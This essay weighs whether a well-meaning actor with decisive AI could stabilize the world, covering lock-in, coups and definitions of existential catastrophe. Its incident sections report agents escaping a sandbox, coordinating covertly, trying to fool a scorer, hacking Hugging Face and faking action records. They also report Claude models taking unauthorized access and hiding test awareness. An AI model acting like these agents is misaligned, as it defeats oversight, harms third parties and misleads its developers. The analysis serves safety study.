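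The closest thing we have to a test of whether power improves people is how autocrats change over time. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2015), in *The Dictator Effect*, found that economies tend to do worse the longer a dictator stays in office. This is only weak evidence against the idea that power improves people, since a dictator who has lasted thirty years may still be afraid of a coup.

The optimist is right that past tyrants are imperfect evidence about a ruler with nothing to fear. But without them we have very little evidence of any kind, and 90–99% is a confident figure to base on so little. Even if such rule did make people happy, some would still call it a catastrophe because nobody but the ruler would have a say.

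### Are institutions a safer bet?

The Congo allows an unusually direct comparison between rule by one person and rule by an institution. Leopold II owned it personally from 1885 until 1908, when an international campaign led the Belgian state to take it over. The worst atrocities then ended, but forced labour continued for decades. The Belgian state was a better ruler than Leopold, but it was still far from benevolent towards the Congolese, who could not vote for its parliament and so could not hold it to account.

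Jones and Olken's result suggests why institutions are safer in general. If who leads a democracy makes little difference to its growth, then democracies give up some of the benefit of an excellent leader in exchange for protection against a terrible one. That exchange is worthwhile when nobody can tell the two apart beforehand, and even more so when the leader may be impossible to remove.

Sharing power among more people can also reduce the risk of malevolent control. Suppose each member of a nine-person council has a 5% chance of being malevolent, and the council decides by majority. If the members are independent, the chance that at least five are malevolent is about 1 in 30,000. But people who take power together usually choose each other. If a ringleader picks eight like-minded friends, the chance of a malevolent majority is closer to 5%. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*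 makes the related point that fewer powerholders probably means fewer value systems shaping the future, though it describes both costs and benefits of diversity.

The sceptic in the debate cites India as evidence for spreading power out. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed perhaps three million people. Independent India has had food crises, but nothing on that scale. An elected government that lets voters starve is likely to lose the next election.

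But optimists who set aside the record of past dictators because AI changes a dictator's situation should be equally ready to set aside some of the record of past democracies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, a government has much less reason to keep its people healthy and educated, even if nobody in it has become more selfish.

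A formal institution can also hide personal rule. The council in Hadshar's story has nine seats and proper procedures, but the executives of one company get their way in it. In nonplus's second large route, the person who ends up in control starts out as an elected head of government. An institution is safer than a person only while its members can refuse orders and remove whoever is in charge. AI that replaces soldiers and officials could take away much of that ability.

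Even if an American-led institution stabilized the world and remained a real democracy, only about 4% of the world's population could vote on what it did, and everyone else would depend on the goodwill of American voters.

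## Would a benevolent actor be competent enough to succeed?

A benevolent leader with a decisive lead would still have five difficult jobs to do, probably within a few months:

1. Align its own most powerful AI.
2. Find out whether it has succeeded.
3. Judge when to act, or whether to act at all.
4. Carry out the act without causing a disaster. An order to disable AI chips, for instance, might also disable data centres that hospitals and power grids rely on.
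5. Manage what follows, including angry governments and people who try to rebuild.

The leading AI companies already attempt the first two tasks with weaker models, so competence at those is easier to judge. Nobody has practised the last three, and the leader may get only one attempt at them.

### Why haste hurts alignment

A leader that develops new models faster to stay ahead has less time to work on each, and its experience with one may not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments, called safety cases. But OpenAI treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because AI becomes complex in new ways at each new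 level of ability.

Haste also weakens alignment tests. Suppose one in ten versions of an AI that a developer might build is aligned, and every aligned version passes the tests. If thorough tests let through 2% of the misaligned versions, then 85% of the versions that pass are aligned. If hurried tests let through 20%, only 36% of them are. These figures are invented, but they show how a sincere developer could be badly wrong about an AI that had passed every test.

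Rare failures take especially long to rule out. After n independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an AI fails less than once in 100,000 decisions would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. If stabilizing the world took 10,000 such decisions, an AI that failed once in 100,000 would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once.

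### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and offline, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they turned a shared software store into a message board, found a way onto the internet, and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

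OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most were looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They knew the attack went beyond their task. The attack was also pointless, because they had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, which the scorer would have accepted.

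OpenAI missed several chances to stop this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July response did not know what this meant.
- On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board.
- OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.
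- The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20.

These were ordinary management failures. OpenAI had both a warning and a tool that would probably have worked. This is partly encouraging, because companies know how to fix such failures, but it also means a leader could fail at alignment without reaching the hard scientific problems.

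The incident does not show that OpenAI's products behave this way. In later tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. Some agents also refused to take part. But a leader trying to stabilize the world would probably depend on its newest and strongest model, the kind that caused most of the trouble in the incident.

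The investigation is limited evidence about competence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreed scope excluded its safeguards and repair plans. They also had to rely on AI for much of the reading. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed better ones. They searched for fakes using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran some of the agents in the original tests. A leader checking a superintelligence might likewise have only similar AI to check it with.

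### A pause and a stronger box

OpenAI paused some training in August and published a list of fixes on August 26. Less than four weeks later, it paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs with no live internet connection, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

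OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Looking for these weaknesses before a model in training used them was good engineering. The company showed that it can admit a mistake, stop work and make repairs.

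An 11-day pause uses up only about an eighth of a three-month lead, and reveals little about whether a company would stop for six months with a rival close behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work, but "neither is stopping."

OpenAI can keep a model offline while it trains, but a leader's AI would need access to the outside world to find and stop dangerous projects anywhere, and it might need to be very good at breaking into other people's computers. The leader would have to remove most of the containment when a mistake would do the most harm. A 35-second halt would help only if somebody noticed the problem in time.

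### What Anthropic and its reviewers found

Amodei warned against treating the July attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened across the industry. Some involved his own company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after somebody misconfigured a test. In a fourth case, Claude took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

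Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both flaws in earlier reports on its models. So a careful developer can find and publish a flaw and still not have removed it by the time it causes trouble.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's first assessment from inside, in November, measured how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, not whether its models were aligned. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This matters for the third job because a leader that underestimates its own speed will think it has longer to decide than it does.

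METR has also looked at Anthropic's claims about alignment, but less closely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. A company that invites critics in is more likely to learn of its mistakes, but so far these critics have published more about Anthropic's speed than about whether its AI is safe.

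Ideally, a developer would check a model's alignment using interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Anthropic's interpretability team once hoped to explain fully how its models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now focuses on research that can help safety work within about 18 months, because developers increasingly need interpretability tools to catch and explain misbehaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

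*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for translating a model's internal activity into text. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the activity from that description. A closer match means the description must carry more information about the activity. The method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. This finding is valuable but worrying, because an AI that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The descriptions can also mislead, because the training does not directly reward them for being faithful.

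Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but its team does not consider them reliable enough as a main line of defence. The older method, reading what a model writes while it reasons, may be becoming less reliable. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar decline for its GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. A developer that had aligned its model would therefore have trouble proving it, and one that had failed to do so might not find out, though this evidence does not show that today's strongest models are misaligned.

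How bad this is depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic could meet the main requirements if they are excellent operations and people who care about safety, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. The incidents of 2026 mostly tested operations, and the companies did badly at first and then improved. The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

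### The unilateralist's curse

Even a leader that had aligned its AI could misjudge whether to act, and the danger grows when several actors can each take a drastic step without the others' consent. Each may honestly ask whether the step would do more good than harm, but a harmful step will still be taken if just one of them judges wrongly. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

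If five well-meaning actors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead with it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position would give up some of their independence. They suggest three ways to do so. The actors can share their evidence and decide together. If they can't talk, each can discount its own enthusiasm, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, knowing that the winner has often overestimated the prize's value. Or each can defer to a vote, a law or some other shared rule, even if it believes the group is wrong.

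The choice of rule matters a great deal. The table shows the same five actors, on the assumption that they are equally good at recognising a beneficial act.

| Rule | Chance a harmful act goes ahead | Chance a beneficial act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority rule does well at preventing both harmful interventions and wrongly blocked rescues. Requiring everyone to agree reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one mistaken actor can then block a rescue.

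AI companies' mistakes would not be fully independent, because the companies read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful act would be 10% under any of these rules, and voting would not help. The unilateralist's curse also disappears if only one actor is able to act. But the leading companies are close enough that several might become able to act within months of each other. The one that acted would then probably be the one most confident in its own AI and judgement.

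The remedies would be hard to use in a secret project. The leader would have to reveal its capabilities to consult other companies or governments, which might then try to stop it. A leader that refuses to consult anyone for this reason loses its best protection against its own mistakes.

### Could AI advisers make up the difference?

An optimist could answer much of this by saying that a leader with an aligned superintelligence wouldn't have to rely on human judgement about when to act or what might go wrong. The AI could predict how each government was likely to respond, point out flaws in the plan, and help to run whatever came afterwards. On this view, people only have to be competent enough to align the AI, which then supplies the competence for everything else.

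AI already gives this kind of help on a small scale. OpenAI's models found holes in the company's containment, and Wijk and colleagues could not have worked through so many long transcripts in six days without AI, even though they found that it was often unreliable. But some kinds of advice are much easier to check than others. An engineer can confirm a security hole by exploiting it, whereas nobody can confirm beforehand that disabling a rival's data centres will not start a war, so the leader would have to trust the AI's advice on that.

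People have to make the riskiest decisions before they have good grounds for trusting an AI adviser. They must decide how fast to train the next model, whether to continue after a warning, and how much evidence of alignment is enough. If they get these wrong, the AI they consult afterwards may be misaligned and may recommend that they give it more power.

Developers could try to avoid this by using each generation of AI to check the next, starting with models weak enough for people to understand. This is probably the best available plan, but errors can build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of checking its successor correctly, five checks in a row will all be correct about 77% of the time. More careful checks would raise that figure, but they take time that a leader in a race lacks.

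A confident adviser can also override good judgement. During the July attack, one agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorized. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. People who are afraid of losing a race might similarly set aside their doubts when an adviser approves.

AI advice would therefore help most with carrying out the act and managing what follows, and least with aligning the first superintelligence and checking the result. Even excellent advice would help only if the leader followed it, which could be hard. If a leader were six months ahead and an honest adviser recommended another year of testing, the leader could follow that advice only by giving up its lead or persuading its rivals to wait too.

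## Could AI make one actor's rule permanent?

A leader that got all this right would then have to stay in power, because somebody could start building dangerous AI again once nobody was there to stop them. Few regimes last more than a couple of centuries, and those that do usually change their aims.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that once AI can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution with uncontested military and economic power could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their argument requires human-level AI but not superintelligence. They mostly leave open whether anyone would do this.

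### What has ended regimes so far

Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Stalin's successor denounced him within three years, and Mao's brought back private business. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. AI might speed up medicine enough to stop ageing, and an AI ruler would not age. But Anders Sandberg estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

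Rulers need soldiers, police and officials, and are often overthrown by them. Among the authoritarian leaders Svolik counted as leaving office unconstitutionally, about two-thirds fell to coups by insiders. Elected leaders are vulnerable too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote in Chile in March 1973, and that the armed forces overthrew him six months later. An army of loyal AI would not defect. It would also make power easier to seize, since, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out, a traditional coup needs many human conspirators and an AI-enabled one might need only a few.

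Unarmed crowds rarely beat an army, but they win when soldiers refuse to shoot or a strike stops the trains and power stations. If AI did the fighting and the work, neither could happen, and rebels would have to resort to sabotage under a government that could afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, so using that much to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. If the price fell tenfold every decade, it would cost less than $1,000 a year after twenty years.

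Other regimes ended because they lost wars, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years. Foreigners can also weaken a regime by living better than its own people do. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A leader that governed the whole world would face neither threat.

The last cause is slow drift in what people value. Printing helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this source of change could end too. Society might eventually discover nearly every possible technology. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, and parents or governments might learn to choose children's preferences as well. A dictator might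 then not need secret police, because the population's preferences would have been chosen to make them approve of him.

### How the lock would work

The mechanism that Finnveden and colleagues describe has six parts:

1. **Store the goal in a mind.** A written constitution cannot tell anyone what its authors would have thought about a case they never imagined. An AI could spend years learning what the founders meant, and the institution could then keep a copy of that AI to consult. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the American constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.
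2. **Copy it without errors.** If each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among nine about once in 80 million. The errors have to be independent, so the copies must be far apart.
3. **Give every essential job to loyal AI.** This covers the army and the police, but also power supply, factories and administration.
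4. **Keep checking that it is loyal.** The institution can reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For a difficult decision it can wake several copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree.
5. **Prepare for disasters.** Asteroids and volcanoes threaten civilization mainly by darkening the sky and killing crops. AI with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could wait for the dust to settle.
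6. **Stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to resist.** The institution would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a comparable army, or leaving for parts of space it does not control.

A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for the next twenty, and then for forty.

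Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the ruler's risk of losing power declines. Suppose the risk is 10% at every stage. The ruler then has about a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or 10,230 years, and is certain to lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10% but halves at each stage, the ruler has an 81% chance of never losing power.

### What could break it

Holden Karnofsky's blog series on Cold Takes argues that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the series' weakest points and called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more careful, but it is still an argument about machines that nobody has built. Finnveden and colleagues consider the paper's arguments about storing goals and fending off threats solid, but they are less sure that AI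 would keep pursuing those goals.

**Value drift.** An AI that runs anything has to keep learning. People's values are bound up with beliefs and habits that change with experience, and if AI is similar, learning could shift its goals too. Resets and cross-checks would help. An institution worried about drift could also forbid its AI to consider troubling arguments, or stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. That would probably prevent drift, which is why Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about the stability of a stagnant civilization that never leaves Earth. But shutting out new arguments would also keep the institution from correcting its mistakes.

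**Internal conflict.** MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copies his own mind until he fills the Politburo, the police and the army. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, which is a reason to doubt that such a regime would last. Each copy would want comfort and power for itself, so the copies would probably distrust one another. AI systems built to serve a shared goal, such as upholding a constitution, would have less to fight over. But a ruler might not want such systems in his army, because they would be loyal to the constitution instead of to him.

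The AI might also take over for itself. One reader of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI was misaligned, its plan might become permanent instead of theirs.

**Rivals in space.** A group that escaped to another star could build whatever AI it liked, out of reach of any ban. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case the first arrivals could keep them indefinitely. This would prevent any one actor from ruling everything, but it would make the first division of space permanent. Countries may start with very unequal access to space. A 2026 Forethought podcast discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States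 could use that to lock its rivals out of space. It also covered how those rivals might fight back, for instance by jamming.

**Reluctant rulers.** Plausibly, almost nobody would build an institution that they could not later change themselves. This offers only limited protection against permanent rule, because a ruler can keep the right to change course and deny it to everyone else. The future then depends on whether one person changes their mind. A dictator might reflect at length or hand power back, though MacAskill thinks reflection is less likely when nobody can press the dictator to justify anything.

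A ruler may also start out with modest aims. If AI makes wars and upheavals come ten times as fast, a person who only wants to live out a natural lifespan in safety has to prepare for several centuries' worth of them. Once they have secured that much stability, they may find that securing much more takes little extra effort.

The objections make it look doubtful that one actor's rule could last trillions of years, but stabilization does not require that. A regime that lasts three centuries is effectively permanent for someone who loses their freedom under it.

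### What lasts is hard to undo

A ban on dangerous AI does not solve the problem if it lapses when its founder dies or its inspectors take bribes. Loyal AI enforcers would fix both faults, which is why a well-meaning leader would want them. But nearly every way for people to remove a bad ruler is also a way for a reckless group to remove a good ban. For example, soldiers who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd can also refuse an order to close an illegal data centre.

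Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AI would protect the ban from coups and hackers, but would stand down if voters decided to lift it. This is better than a ruler whom nobody can remove, but the ban would last only as long as a majority wanted it, and the arrangement works only if the vote is honest. A ruler who controlled what people heard, or who had designed the voters, could hold elections without risking defeat.

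The danger from AI is a reason to keep the ban, but not to keep any particular person in charge of enforcing it. A constitution could make the ban very hard to repeal and its enforcers easy to dismiss, much as a country can keep its murder laws while changing its government. But the enforcers would command the army, so they could resist being dismissed.

### Could anyone make the leader give power back?

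A leader could sincerely promise to step down once the danger had passed. But others have little reason to rely on that promise if the leader will be able to break it without consequences. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months. They stepped down on time, partly because they had no army of their own to keep them in office. Sulla and Julius Caesar did have such armies. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC and chose to give it up a few years later. Caesar had himself made dictator for life, and a group of senators killed him within weeks. A ruler guarded by loyal AI could also choose whether to give up power, but wouldn't have to fear being assassinated for keeping it.

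So the test for any limit on a leader is who could enforce it after the leader had a change of heart. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025, is about how people might seize power, but its three risk factors bear on this test too:

- **AI loyal to one person.** Heads of government or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them alone, and then nobody else would have to agree to a coup.
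- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could build in a hidden loyalty to themselves. Military robots might pass every security test and turn on the government years later.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI that outclasses everyone at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking.

The remedies recommended in response would have AI developers write and enforce rules against helping with coups, have their models audited for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest models with several independent parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

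These measures are sensible if no leader is dominant and the goal is to keep it that way. But they fit badly with stabilization, as does Cotra's rule that companies must sell any model they use internally, because the leader would have to share the advantage it relies on.

**Models that refuse.** Anthropic already trains its model Claude on a rule of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should think and behave, tells it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. The document argues that power grabs have always needed many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this check unless it also refuses to take part. To judge legitimacy, Claude is meant to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. *Corporations Constituting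 Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, calls this treatment of conscientious objection the most striking part of the document and quotes the line that the rule holds "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

This rule would be a real obstacle to a rogue executive who wanted help quickly. It would be much less of one to a company determined to go ahead, because the company could train a model without the rule. The constitution tells Claude to withhold its help in such a case, but not to sabotage the company or resist retraining. This is sensible, because a model that fought its developers whenever it judged them illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgement was wrong. But it leaves Anthropic able to remove the rule whenever it chooses.

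The American constitution gets much of its force from being hard to amend, but in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is far too early to make Claude's as hard to amend. Lawfare objects that the document borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product over which Anthropic keeps the final say. The constitution also covers only mainline, general-access models. Anthropic acknowledges that some models built for specialized uses do not fully fit it, and a would-be ruler would presumably ask for a specialized one. For the rule to pass the test, someone outside the company would need a veto over retraining.

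**Time limits.** A leader's mandate could expire after a set period, such as ten years. This works well against inertia, since continuing would take a deliberate decision. But the limit needs an enforcer if the leader wants to stay, as the Romans found. And if nobody has solved alignment by the end of the term, the leader can truthfully say that stepping down would be dangerous, and could make the same argument ten years later.

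**Shared control.** Governments have long tried to prevent coups by dividing force between rival units, so that no one commander controls all of it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies the idea to AI and adds the condition that no single coalition should be able to disable every means of recovery. A country could fail to meet this condition even if it bought military AI from three companies, because all three might run in data centres with the same owner. Sharing control between countries would be safer in this respect, because each could back up its objections with its own army, but each could also use that army to protect its own illegal AI project.

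**Distributed keys.** Cryptographers can divide a digital key among nine people so that it takes any five of them to use it. Suppose the AI enforcers stop work each year unless enough of the nine keyholders renew the enforcers' authority. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to renew a good ban. Under a bad ruler, a brave keyholder refuses half the time and a frightened one only 10% of the time. If the keyholders decide independently, the results are as follows.

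| Keyholders needed to renew | Good ban lapses within 50 years | Brave keyholders stop a bad ruler, per year | Frightened keyholders stop a bad ruler, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.2% | 50% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 34% | 91% | 5% |
| 9 of 9 | Almost certain | 99.8% | 61% |

A simple majority rule works very well if the keyholders are brave. A good ban hardly ever lapses by accident, and a bad ruler would probably be gone within a couple of years. When keyholders are frightened, only a rule close to unanimity gives much protection, and that rule would soon end a good ban too. A bad ruler has a strong incentive to frighten the keyholders or replace them with friends, so where the keyholders live and who guards them matter more than how many there are.

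Keys also have a technical weakness. They constrain a ruler only if the AI will stop without them, and a ruler with enough chips could train another AI without a lock. The ruler's AI might also break the lock. Given the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, we can't assume that today's cryptography would hold against the most capable AI.

**AI that enforces the limit.** AI could make one actor's rule permanent, but it might also be the first technology that could solve the commitment problem. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree could jointly build AI that embodies their compromise and give it the military power to enforce it. MacAskill describes treaties that work the same way, in which each country checks that all of the other's military and police AI is loyal to the treaty. A leader bound like this could not stay past the end of its term,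 because its own army would remove it.

Of all these devices, this is the only one that does not depend on people being able to overpower the leader later. However, the parties would have to verify what an AI is loyal to, including whether it has secret loyalties, and Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet trust its tools as a main line of defence. They would also have to write the terms well, because an army that no ruler could corrupt would also follow a drafting mistake, and nobody could persuade it not to. They could add a procedure for amending the terms, but anyone who gained control of that procedure would also control the army.

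The leader would have to accept all this while others could still make it a condition of their cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that people can arrange agreements to share power only in advance, when nobody knows who will come out ahead. An American president, a Chinese president and the head of an AI company might each agree to limits on the winner if they thought one of the others could win. Once one of them has a decisive lead and an obedient army, the other two have nothing to bargain with.

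## Would permanent rule by a well-meaning actor be an existential catastrophe?

Permanent rule by a kind leader who won the AI race could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived in safety and comfort. On the standard definitions, the answer depends on how much of humanity's potential the regime destroys and whether anyone can get it back, not on who rules. A democracy would therefore cause an existential catastrophe if its voters irreversibly gave up most of what the future could offer, while a dictator who kept all of that within reach would not.

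### The definitions

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), introduced the term for a danger that would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the possible disasters into four kinds:

- *Bangs*: intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly.
- *Crunches*: human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a stage with far greater abilities than ours.
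- *Shrieks*: posthumanity arrives, but achieves only a very small part of what is possible and desirable.
- *Whimpers*: a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

A kind ruler could easily cause a crunch or a shriek. One of Bostrom's crunches is a world government dominated by a religious or ecological movement that uses surveillance to stay in power and stops technological progress. One of his shrieks is a world that reflects only the values of the few people who controlled the first superintelligence. Both groups might mean well. By contrast, he classes "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, even three centuries of tyranny would take up only 0.03% of its future.

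In a 2013 paper, Bostrom changed the second half of his definition to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" and renamed the categories. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point where technology can do as much as it ever could. In *flawed realization*, humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably bad.

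The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His definition includes an *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord classifies these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the summary in *Dystopia*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, nobody wants an *undesired* dystopia, some people want an *enforced* one, and most people want a *desired* one.

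If a kind ruler created a dystopia, it would probably be a desired one. But it could become an undesired dystopia if AI enforcers kept applying a badly written rule after everyone, including the ruler, had come to hate it.

Other definitions replace potential with *expected value*, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes this more precise by using extinction as the yardstick. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

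E(before) − E(after) > α × (E(before) − E(extinct))

Here E(before) is the expected value of the future without the event, E(after) is its expected value with the event, and E(extinct) is its expected value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. Greaves suggests setting the threshold fraction α at 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

None of these definitions mentions who is in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closer, listing permanent human disempowerment as a separate endpoint. It also treats biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful agency as separate things that need not share a scale. Under a kind permanent ruler, humanity would survive and keep its civilizational capacity, but nearly everyone would lose much of their meaningful agency.

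Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that the "permanent and unintentional disempowerment" of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. This does not settle whether permanent rule by a human would be one, because a person who uses obedient AI to disempower everyone else does so intentionally.

### When is a loss permanent?

Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it, this dictatorship has destroyed none of that potential, because a free and flourishing future remains possible. Greaves rejects this definition of potential for that reason. Defining potential as expected value gives a more sensible result. If the dictatorship is worthless while it lasts, it destroys about 99% of the expected value of humanity's future.

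Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who discuss a similar case, add that people suffer a second existential catastrophe if their last hope of escape later disappears, because they lose most of the value they had left. Escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

If a well-meaning ruler's army never disobeys, their rule may end only if they change their mind. The chance of that might be far higher than a 1% chance of revolution, so it could greatly affect whether their rule counts as an existential catastrophe.

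People living under the regime may also be unable to tell whether the loss is permanent. In another of Greaves's examples, AI has made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably keeps hoping. She would prefer to say that the existential catastrophe happened at the takeover, not when people found out about it. Even without any deceit, a well-meaning regime could wrongly believe that change was still possible. Its ruler might sincerely promise to stay open to new ideas while relying on AI advisers whose values nobody could change anymore.

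Permanent rule does not necessarily cause permanent loss, since a ruler who stays in power for a million years may leave every good future open. A regime that lasts only fifty years might still cause permanent loss, for example by letting a few companies take irreversible possession of most of the resources in space.

### Four kinds of permanent rule

Four hypothetical rulers all mean well, and nobody can remove them. The first governs kindly by the moral views of the 2020s and never lets them change. The second only stops people from building technology that could destroy civilization. The third controls everything but keeps reflecting and revising policy. The fourth gives everyone a comfortable life and forbids growth.

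| | Bostrom | Ord | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed values** | Yes, if today's values are badly wrong | Yes, if they miss a major harm | Depends on how wrong they are |
| **Protection only** | No, unless the ban blocks most progress | No, with the same exception | Probably a gain |
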